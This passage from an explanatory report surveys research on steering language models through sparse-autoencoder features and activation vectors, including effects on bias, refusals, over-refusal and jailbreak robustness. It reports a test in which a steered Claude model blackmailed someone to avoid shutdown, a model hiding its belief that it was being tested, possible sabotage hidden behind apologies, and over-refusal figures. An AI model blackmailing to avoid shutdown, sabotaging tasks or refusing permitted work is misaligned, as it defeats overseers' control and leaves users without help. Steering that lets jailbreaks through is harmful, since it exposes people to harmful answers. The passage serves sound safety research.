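An apology would count as evidence only if it were more likely after sabotage than after an honest mistake. Suppose that someone starts with a 1% suspicion of sabotage, and that the model apologizes 95% of the time in either case. After the apology, the probability of sabotage is

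(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.01

This is still 1%, so the apology has added nothing.

A detailed explanation from the model is weak evidence too, as Grok's account of its own instructions was. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5.2 about its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, it endorsed the document but added each time that they shouldn't trust the endorsement because it had been trained on the text. Asking a model why it did something can still be useful, since the answer may mention a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look up in the log.

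A better test would give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel and architecture tasks many times, keep full logs, and have people score the results without knowing which model produced them. Anthropic has said the two models perform about equally in these areas. If Fable 5.2 did clearly worse without showing a fallback notice, the announced limits could not explain it, and Anthropic would have to account for the difference.

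## Turning single features up and down inside a model

Steering vectors, which Anthropic named among its possible limits on Claude Fable 5, usually come from examples of the behavior a developer wants to change. In 2024 Anthropic tested a method that starts without such examples. A separate network splits the model's activations into millions of directions, called features, and a researcher turns one of them up or down. Each feature has a label, so in principle a developer could reduce a bias or strengthen refusals by picking the right feature from a list. Moderate changes do steer the model, but they often change something else as well, and developers can't reliably predict the effects from the labels.

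### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers turned to features because a model's neurons, the individual units that do its calculations, seemed to mix too many unrelated concepts to be useful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a well-known case from an image model, in which the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions, which researchers have to separate before they can study or control any of them.

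A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to copy activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give a plain account of the method. For an activation h, the autoencoder calculates a value f for each feature. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction d by its value and adding up the results:

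ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training looks for the features that minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies of the activation, and the second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance. The autoencoder therefore has to represent each activation with only a few features, many of which correspond to something a person would recognize. The largest autoencoder Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features.

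For an example with two numbers, say the coffee feature has the direction (1, 0) and the politeness feature has (0.6, 0.8). A polite sentence about coffee gives the activation (3.1, 0.8). The autoencoder describes this as 2.5 of coffee and 1 of politeness, since 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.1, 0.8). A researcher can now clamp the coffee feature, which means holding it at a fixed value c whatever the text is about:

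h′ = h + (c − f)d

With c at 10, the activation becomes (3.1, 0.8) + 7.5 × (1, 0) = (10.6, 0.8). In a text that has nothing to do with coffee, f is 0 and the clamp adds the full 10. The push is strongest where the feature is least relevant, which may be one reason clamping disturbs unrelated tasks. Some researchers instead add the same amount of d everywhere, or multiply the feature's existing value, so strength values are not comparable across studies that use different methods.

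The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024, when Anthropic turned up a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model, known as Golden Gate Claude, talked about the bridge. This showed how strongly a feature could control the model, but it made the model a poor assistant, since people who ask for a recipe or help with their taxes don't want to hear about a bridge. Steering could also have a small, slightly absurd effect. With a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its normal maximum, the model's advice for getting to a grocery store down the street changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

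### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) used the same model to measure how reliably feature steering works and what side effects it has, which a few striking examples could not establish. The researchers chose 29 features, most with labels related to social bias or politics, and tried nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that checks for stereotypes in nine categories such as age and religion, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

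Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on ability, and this range was about the same for all 29 features. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply. In an example from *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024), the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". With the "Gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it wrote a single ending with "she" and commented that nursing was historically a female field. At 12, it greeted the user and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

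Moving the same feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, the opposite of what the feature's name suggests. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not particularly respond to text about age.

On political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Surprisingly, it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised that share by only 3.9. Anthropic suggested that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. This is plausible, because people who hold one of these opinions often hold the other, and the model learned from what they wrote.

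Prompts produced similar spillovers, so steering is probably not their only cause. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the researchers told it to generally support abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when they told it to generally oppose abortion.

The most promising feature was "Neutrality and impartiality". Turning it up lowered bias in all nine BBQ categories, with the largest falls for age, disability and physical appearance, but also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ questions. Anthropic charted these changes without stating exact figures, but it did give figures for a similar feature, "Multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, that feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy.

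The effect of a separate feature for political neutrality is harder to judge. Steering with it raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic took as a sign of neutrality. But a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the model was balanced or ignoring the question.

Ronge and colleagues object that the safe range may mean less than it seems to, because a feature that does nothing will also leave a model's MMLU score unchanged. This could be true of the feature about immigrants taking jobs, which barely changed answers on its own subject, but not of the feature for opposition to abortion, which changed half of the answers on abortion within the safe range. Developers would therefore have to check both the target effect and the ability scores for each feature. Anthropic had done so for only 29 features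 out of millions, and only with multiple-choice questions.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Steering can also target behaviours other than social bias, such as refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether adjusting a single feature could make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests without retraining.

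The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer, allowing only 32 features to be active at a time. Then they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these to 12 on a sample of 250 test questions and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently, feature 22373. They selected it by its effect rather than by a label, partly because Anthropic had found that labels don't reliably predict effects.

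The main tests of refusal were WildGuard, which includes harmful requests disguised as research or role-play, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a third test, Crescendo, an attacker leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school-level math problems. For comparison, the researchers tried a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety before answering.

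| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Attack success rate (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
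| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The gain in safety carried over from one request about Molotov cocktails to many other kinds of harm. But with the feature set to 10, refusals of harmless WildGuard requests rose by 35 points, slightly more than refusals of harmful ones did. Raising the setting from 10 to 12 stopped another 5% of harmful requests but also another 28% of harmless ones, a poor trade-off for almost any product.

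The loss of knowledge and reasoning is more surprising. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. With the feature set to 12, the model kept only a quarter of its original lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark questions that the steered model refused, so over-refusal doesn't explain the fall. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Scores fell even in mathematics, where the questions don't sound dangerous.

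The system prompt was less effective than steering against disguised requests but about as effective against Crescendo, and it barely changed accuracy. However, it caused more needless refusals than steering on XSTest.

The researchers also turned up a feature that made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and in one answer the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering, whatever the feature is about, and is unlikely to be another case of the safety tax.

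The choice of layer may have made the side effects worse. O'Brien and colleagues steered at the sixth of 32 layers because their autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations most accurately there. In a different model, Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tends to make behavior chaotic, and that the middle layers offer the best compromise between impact and control. They based this on examples rather than systematic measurement, so it is uncertain how much a later layer would have helped O'Brien and colleagues. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern was similar: refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on GSM8K.

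### Why a label may not predict the effect

Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a second language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers can score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature will be active. Nobody turns the feature up during this process, so the label describes only the text that activates it. The effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature.

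A feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" is active in text that discusses gender bias, including text that describes stereotypes. Turning the feature up makes the model's internal state more like its state when reading such text. This might make the model more careful about stereotypes, or it might make stereotyped responses more likely, and we can't tell which from the label.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a Claude model that were both active on the word "green" and both directly promoted words for green. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, turning down the first feature changed the answer to "red", while turning down the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colors, and turning it down did change the answer when the question was about green's code.

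The researchers then tested whether tracing such connections helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. Their score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. When Opus saw only the passages that most strongly activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the words each feature directly promoted and the feature's connections to later features, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, but the 0.457 score suggests that activating passages alone are a very poor basis for choosing among similar features.

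Choosing the wrong feature can matter for safety. The same team compared several features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognized the test and refused to take part. Turning up one of the features made it commit the blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. The features' connections suggested that the harmful one was linked to acting on desperation and the others only to talking about it.

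Labels can also misdescribe what activates a feature. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's basic method on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders, and much of it worked. Turning up a coffee feature changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning up a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue even cheerful openings in a melancholy tone. But in a later layer, a feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When they turned it down and had the model finish a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Two other features had the same label but different effects.

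Even when a feature is labeled correctly, the right strength is uncertain. Ronge and colleagues turned up a tennis feature on the sentence "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completed with baseball. The model switched to soccer at a strength of 1 and discussed tennis only at 2. They chose examples to expose weaknesses, so their work can't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning where safety is critical. That standard is fair for a safety control, but stricter than a developer would need for adjusting a chatbot's tone.

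### Fine-tuned models and newer directions

Fine-tuning may make precise steering harder. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared activation steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference did not show in overall scores. The paper suggests it arises because fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, so steering along one of them changes several behaviors at once.

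This is a concern for chatbots, since companies fine-tune all of them, but it does not hold for every model and feature. Claude 3 Sonnet was a fine-tuned assistant, and some of Anthropic's features greatly changed the answers they were meant to change. The result also concerns activation steering in general, so it applies less directly to autoencoder features. Its more useful lesson is that researchers should record which outputs a steered model stops producing, because a bias score can improve for the wrong reason.

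By late 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift toward practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both changes concern much more than steering, so they are weak evidence about how well steering works.

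Some newer tools read activations without changing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Reading activations can't damage a model's answers, but a wrong description could mislead people who rely on it.

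Other researchers doubt that anyone needs autoencoders to find useful controls. Cammarata, who helped establish the view that single neurons respond to unrelated things, now argues as a working hypothesis that he and others misread the early evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. A developer could then avoid the expense of training an autoencoder.

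Automatic labels can also miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore choose neurons by their contribution to the model's output as well as by what activates them.

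## Steering against needless refusals and its cost in safety

Someone staging a play might ask a chatbot how to make a realistic prop knife, and a cautious model may refuse because the question resembles one about real weapons. O'Brien and colleagues made such refusals more common by turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Other researchers have steered models in the opposite direction, hoping to reduce over-refusal without retraining. The steered models answer more harmless requests, but they also become easier to trick into answering harmful ones.

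Needless refusals are fairly rare in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. The rates can be much higher for harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models such as Claude Opus 5 refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that safety-trained models also tend to refuse legitimate requests for help with analyzing malware and securing computer systems.

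Activation steering can only prevent refusals that the model itself writes. On the hard part of OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the needless refusals.

Developers who are willing to train a model can reduce over-refusal by fine-tuning a single layer, using a method described in *Just Enough Shifts*. Steering takes even fewer resources, since a few hundred examples are enough to build a vector.

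### Three checks on a steered model

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering against over-refusal changes only what it should. They call this property specificity and distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity means that it keeps the behavior most closely related to the target. Here, it should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
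- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behavior when the inputs shift, for example when someone adds a jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's refusals.

The study tested five steering methods on four open-weight models with two to eight billion parameters. The simplest method uses the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples as the steering vector. A linear probe trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its weights as the vector. A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines the linear probe and SSV approaches. The fifth method, PartialOR, is designed to separate needless refusals from justified ones before steering.

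The experiment gave the methods a fair chance to reduce needless refusals without weakening necessary ones. Each vector came from 256 examples, which included harmful requests paired with refusals so that the vector would preserve those refusals. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength that best balanced answering many harmless requests with answering few harmful ones. They then tested responses to harmless requests on PHTest, which had supplied some of the training examples, and on the hard part of OR-Bench. Finally, they tested responses to 100 harmful requests combined with 25 known jailbreaks.

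The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | MMLU accuracy | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of means | 92% | 58% | 48% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 75% | 55% | 87% | 25% |
| SSV | 88% | 22% | 47% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 48% | 58% | 94% | 32% |
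| PartialOR | 93% | 100% | 54% | 94% | 30% |

The PartialOR version answers every OR-Bench request, loses almost no knowledge and handles plain harmful requests nearly as safely as before, but its share of safe responses to jailbreaks falls from 55% to 30%. A developer who didn't look at the jailbreak results might well release it. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss for this model as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting level and equals 19 to 30 percentage points.

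The other models followed the same pattern. Safety against jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Results on the first two checks were usually good, but SSV cut Qwen-2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%, and three methods made Llama-3.2-3B's responses to plain harmful requests 7 or 8 points less safe.

Including harmful requests among the examples made little difference. The difference of means lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety against jailbreaks by 28 points with or without them. SSV lowered it by 19 points with them and 32 without, but with them the steered model answered fewer OR-Bench requests than the unsteered model, although the steering was meant to reduce needless refusals.

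Goyal and Daumé conclude that the methods that reduce over-refusal most also tend to weaken robustness most. The connection looks loose, though, as some methods reduce over-refusal more for a given loss of robustness. On Llama-3.1-8B, PartialOR gained 57 points on OR-Bench and lost 25 points in robustness to jailbreaks, while the difference of means gained only 15 and lost 28.

Whether to accept the loss of safety depends partly on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming in a week, and 50 harmful requests that use jailbreaks. At the rates for the linear probe, steering would prevent about 100 needless refusals and allow about 15 more harmful answers. This may be acceptable for a small model that provides little more than a search engine would, but not for one that could help someone commit a serious crime.

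### Why a model can pass two checks and fail the third

A simplified model of refusal makes the result easier to understand. Suppose that a direction w tracks how dangerous a request looks, and that the model refuses when its activation h scores above 5 along that direction. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The second term is the same for every request. If it equals −2, all scores fall by 2:

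| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop knife for a play | 6 | 4 | Now answered |
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 7 | Still refused |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 5.5 | 3.5 | Now answered |

The model refuses a plain harmful request by a wide enough margin that it still refuses after steering. A jailbreak already removes most of that margin, so the same small change is enough to make the model answer. A test set of only plain harmful requests would therefore show no damage.

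Goyal and Daumé found some support for this explanation when they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in an activation, and they did not test whether this closeness causes the failures. They note that a developer could also tune the vector on jailbreaks, but doubt that this would protect against new ones.

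The same weakness appeared in a task that does not involve refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from memory when the two conflicted. Llama-3.1-8B had given the text's answer to 35% of such questions, and steering raised this to between 52% and 57%. Its accuracy without any text stayed about the same. But when the text was irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball championship for a question about the 1994 one, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, apparently because steering made the model rely on irrelevant text too.

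### Vectors learned from harmless data

In the refusal experiments, the developer at least knows that the vector affects safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the developer has less reason to worry, because the vectors are built entirely from harmless requests. The developer steers its own model to make it more useful, and attackers can send the model messages but cannot change the steering.

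The researchers built a compliance vector and a JSON vector for each of three models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each with a cooperative reply and a refusal. The JSON vector came from 400 pairs of prompts, one with a request to answer in JSON, a format that software can read, and one without. Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

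The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, although the unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless requests, which left little room for improvement. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. An existing automated attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often on the steered model, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increase from 10% to 14% in one of them is a difference of two answers.

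The compliance results probably overstate the effect a careful developer would see. Xiong and colleagues chose the steering strength by looking for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who wanted to keep justified refusals would have chosen differently. This objection does not apply to the JSON vector, because Xiong and colleagues chose its layer for the validity of its output. Its smaller effect is therefore more worrying.

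The measured size of the effect also depends on which automatic judge is used to count refusals. On a second set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% according to one judge and 86% according to another. With the compliance vector, both rates fell, to 11% and 30% respectively, but the gap between them leaves the true refusal rate very uncertain.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to how an answer begins. A model's first few words usually settle whether it refuses or helps, since each later word has to fit what came before. The researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities token by token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Even a vector for formatting can affect whether the model refuses, because an answer in JSON opens with a bracket where a refusal would open with an apology.

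When the activations were projected onto a plane, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. This evidence is weaker because the two vectors moved nearly the same share of requests, yet the JSON vector reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals by only 2 or 3 points on the second set of harmful requests.

Building the compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with cooperative answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals partly remedied the loss of safety. In a test on Llama-3-8B, plain harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with this vector, compared with 36% with the original. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time, close to the 73% for the unsteered model. These results are more encouraging than what Goyal and Daumé saw when they added harmful examples, but they come from one model that rarely refused harmless requests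 anyway, so it is hard to tell how well the new vector still reduces needless refusals.

The later conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch, testing the steered model for safety before release and again whenever they change the vector, layer or strength.

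### Overlap with the refusal direction

Vectors for unrelated behaviors can also make a model safer. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested nine behaviors on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behavior, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were mostly below 15 points for plain harmful requests and often above 30 when the researchers added simple jailbreaks.

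Steering toward flattery or openness generally made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, which makes intuitive sense. Other effects are harder to explain by the meaning of the trait. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights or toward coordinating with other AI systems made jailbreaks less successful.

Li and colleagues looked for the explanation in geometry. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that is linked to refusing. They compared each steering vector v with this refusal direction r by their cosine similarity:

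cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A vector with a negative value partly pushes the model away from refusing, regardless of its name. In the simplified model of refusal, this happens when w·v is negative.

The similarity correlated closely with the effect on safety. Under one kind of attack, the correlation was −0.92 or stronger in the five larger models. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no correlation under that attack but a strong one in the other two settings. The effect was also steeper in the larger Qwen models, which is a reason for caution about steering still larger ones.

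The same overlap with the refusal direction seems to affect harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness, which opposed that direction, made Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests. The vector against LGBTQ rights, which pointed along it, caused many more needless refusals. Steering a model along the refusal direction therefore increases both safety and needless refusals, and steering against it reduces both.

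When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B, so overlap does not seem to be the whole explanation for the effect on safety. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they had removed. Both are plausible, but a reduction of about a fifth is small given a correlation above 0.9. The correlations rest on only nine behaviors per model, and evidence from a wider range of behaviors weighs against using overlap to predict side effects.

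### Repairing the vector

Other researchers have optimized the steering vector instead of removing a fixed direction. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary steering vector and adjusts it so that the model's later activations match those of the steered model on prompts where steering is useful. On prompts that need protection, the activations should match those of whichever model behaves better, usually the unsteered one.

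They applied this to a vector that makes models refuse more. On Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Version | Harmless requests fully answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Adjusted vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |

The adjusted vector lost almost three quarters of the safety gain, but it still beat the unsteered model in both columns, which is roughly what a developer who wants fewer needless refusals is looking for. Llama-3.1-8B did not show the same result. It answered 41.0% of harmless requests with the adjusted vector, compared with 43.7% without steering. Aravindan and colleagues used only plain harmful requests, so they did not test robustness to jailbreaks.

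*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) takes an approach closer to that of Li and colleagues, but uses optimization to find the harmful part of the vector, while limiting how much the intended effect may weaken and how many harmless requests the model may refuse. Its conference abstract reports much less damage to safety, including under types of attack not used in the optimization, with little effect on needless refusals. If this result holds widely, most of the safety loss is avoidable. A developer could also apply the vector only to requests that need it.

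### Replacing part of the model

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which changes the model before anyone steers it. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which turns one list of numbers into another. The method replaces the MLP in one layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input.

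If x is the input and φ sets most features to zero, the transcoder calculates its features z and its output y as

z = φ(xW₁ + b₁)

y = zW₂ + b₂

In Gemma-3-4B, the replacement has 65,536 features, and steering can change only 256 of them. The rest of the model stays frozen while the transcoder trains on the sum of three losses:

total loss = target loss (steering on) + protection loss (steering on) + fidelity loss (steering off)

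The first loss rewards the target behavior. The second compares the steered model's answers to harmful requests with those of the original model and penalizes any difference. The third keeps the new model close to the original when nobody is steering it. The researchers apply a temporary steering vector during training so that the transcoder learns to limit the damage steering causes. They then discard that vector, freeze the transcoder and use an existing method to build a new vector from its features.

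Yu and colleagues steered models toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. They trained their protection, SSV, on harmful requests from one dataset and tested it on 1,073 requests from three others. Replacing the original steering with SSV lowered Gemma-3-4B's attack success rate from 42.46% to 14.42%. The unsteered model's rate was 11.44%, so SSV removed about 90% of the increase caused by steering. The corrigibility score hardly changed, going from 79.74% to 79.57%. On Gemma-3-12B, attack success fell from 34.97% to 12.91%.

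Replacing part of the model seems to work better than repairing the steering vector with OPIUM, at least on Gemma. With OPIUM alone, Gemma-3-4B had an attack success rate of 38.85%, not far below the 45.85% with the unrepaired vector. OPIUM worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate was 17.41%, almost the same as without steering. Adding the replacement to OPIUM helped little on that model.

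The replacement requires examples of both the target behavior and the behavior to protect, as well as a separate training run, so it gives up part of steering's advantage over fine-tuning. The replacement can also change the model's behavior when steering is off. Gemma-3-12B's corrigibility score rose from 73.15% to 78.19% with the replacement alone. Steering then added about 6 points, compared with about 9 in the original model, so the higher final score did not come from better steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement slightly weakened the target effect of the ordinary difference-of-means vector, from 83.15% to 82.23%.

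Yu and colleagues did not report general abilities, such as MMLU scores, or refusals of harmless requests. Their unseen datasets contain plain harmful requests, so the results show that protection carries over to new topics and wording but not that it withstands jailbreaks. The method also has not been tested on over-refusal. Over-refusal may be a harder target than corrigibility, because the training would have to make the model answer questions about prop knives without changing its answers to very similar harmful questions.

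## What else changes when one behavior is steered

The experiments on refusal each checked for a few side effects that the researchers had in mind. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published a much broader search. They steered three small open-weight models toward one behavior at a time and had a judge model score the answers on a fixed list of 67 behaviors. They wanted to know how many side effects a steering vector usually has, and whether a developer can predict them without running the steered model.

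### How the experiment worked

The 67 behaviors come from general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using humor and refusing borderline requests. For each behavior, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, with the behavior expressed in one prompt of each pair and suppressed in the other. They built separate vectors for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

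The researchers kept a vector only if it reliably moved the judge's score for its target behavior in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Behaviors whose vectors were dropped stayed on the list of possible side effects.

A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it. A request for a poem about autumn gives a model no reason to refuse, so it can't show whether steering has weakened refusals. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts, 16 of each of six kinds: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

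For every vector, the model answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths, spread evenly across the range in which its text stayed coherent. This produced 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated each answer from 1 to 4 on 64 of the behaviors and gave a yes or no for the other three.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. If s is the score for some behavior at steering strength α, and ᾱ is the average strength, the slope of the line is

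slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the five strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and steering toward humor raises the empathy score from 2.0 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1. The slope is 0.1/0.01 = 10. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a total change of 0.4 points. Ong and colleagues averaged the slopes over all prompts and counted two behaviors as linked if the average was clearly different from zero after correcting for testing thousands of pairs.

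### How many side effects there were

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were linked, depending on the model. On average, each steered behavior had about 22 side effects in Gemma-3-4B and 32 or 33 in the other two models. The number varied a lot between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

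Most of the changes were small. The median for linked pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and this covers the whole range from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. A developer who goes from no steering to full strength should expect roughly half of it. Hardly anyone would notice a tenth of a point on one behavior, though two dozen such changes at once might give the model a different feel. A few effects were much larger. These are among the strongest in Gemma-3-4B:

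| Steered toward | Behavior that also changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the rule behind a refusal | Initiative | +1.09 |
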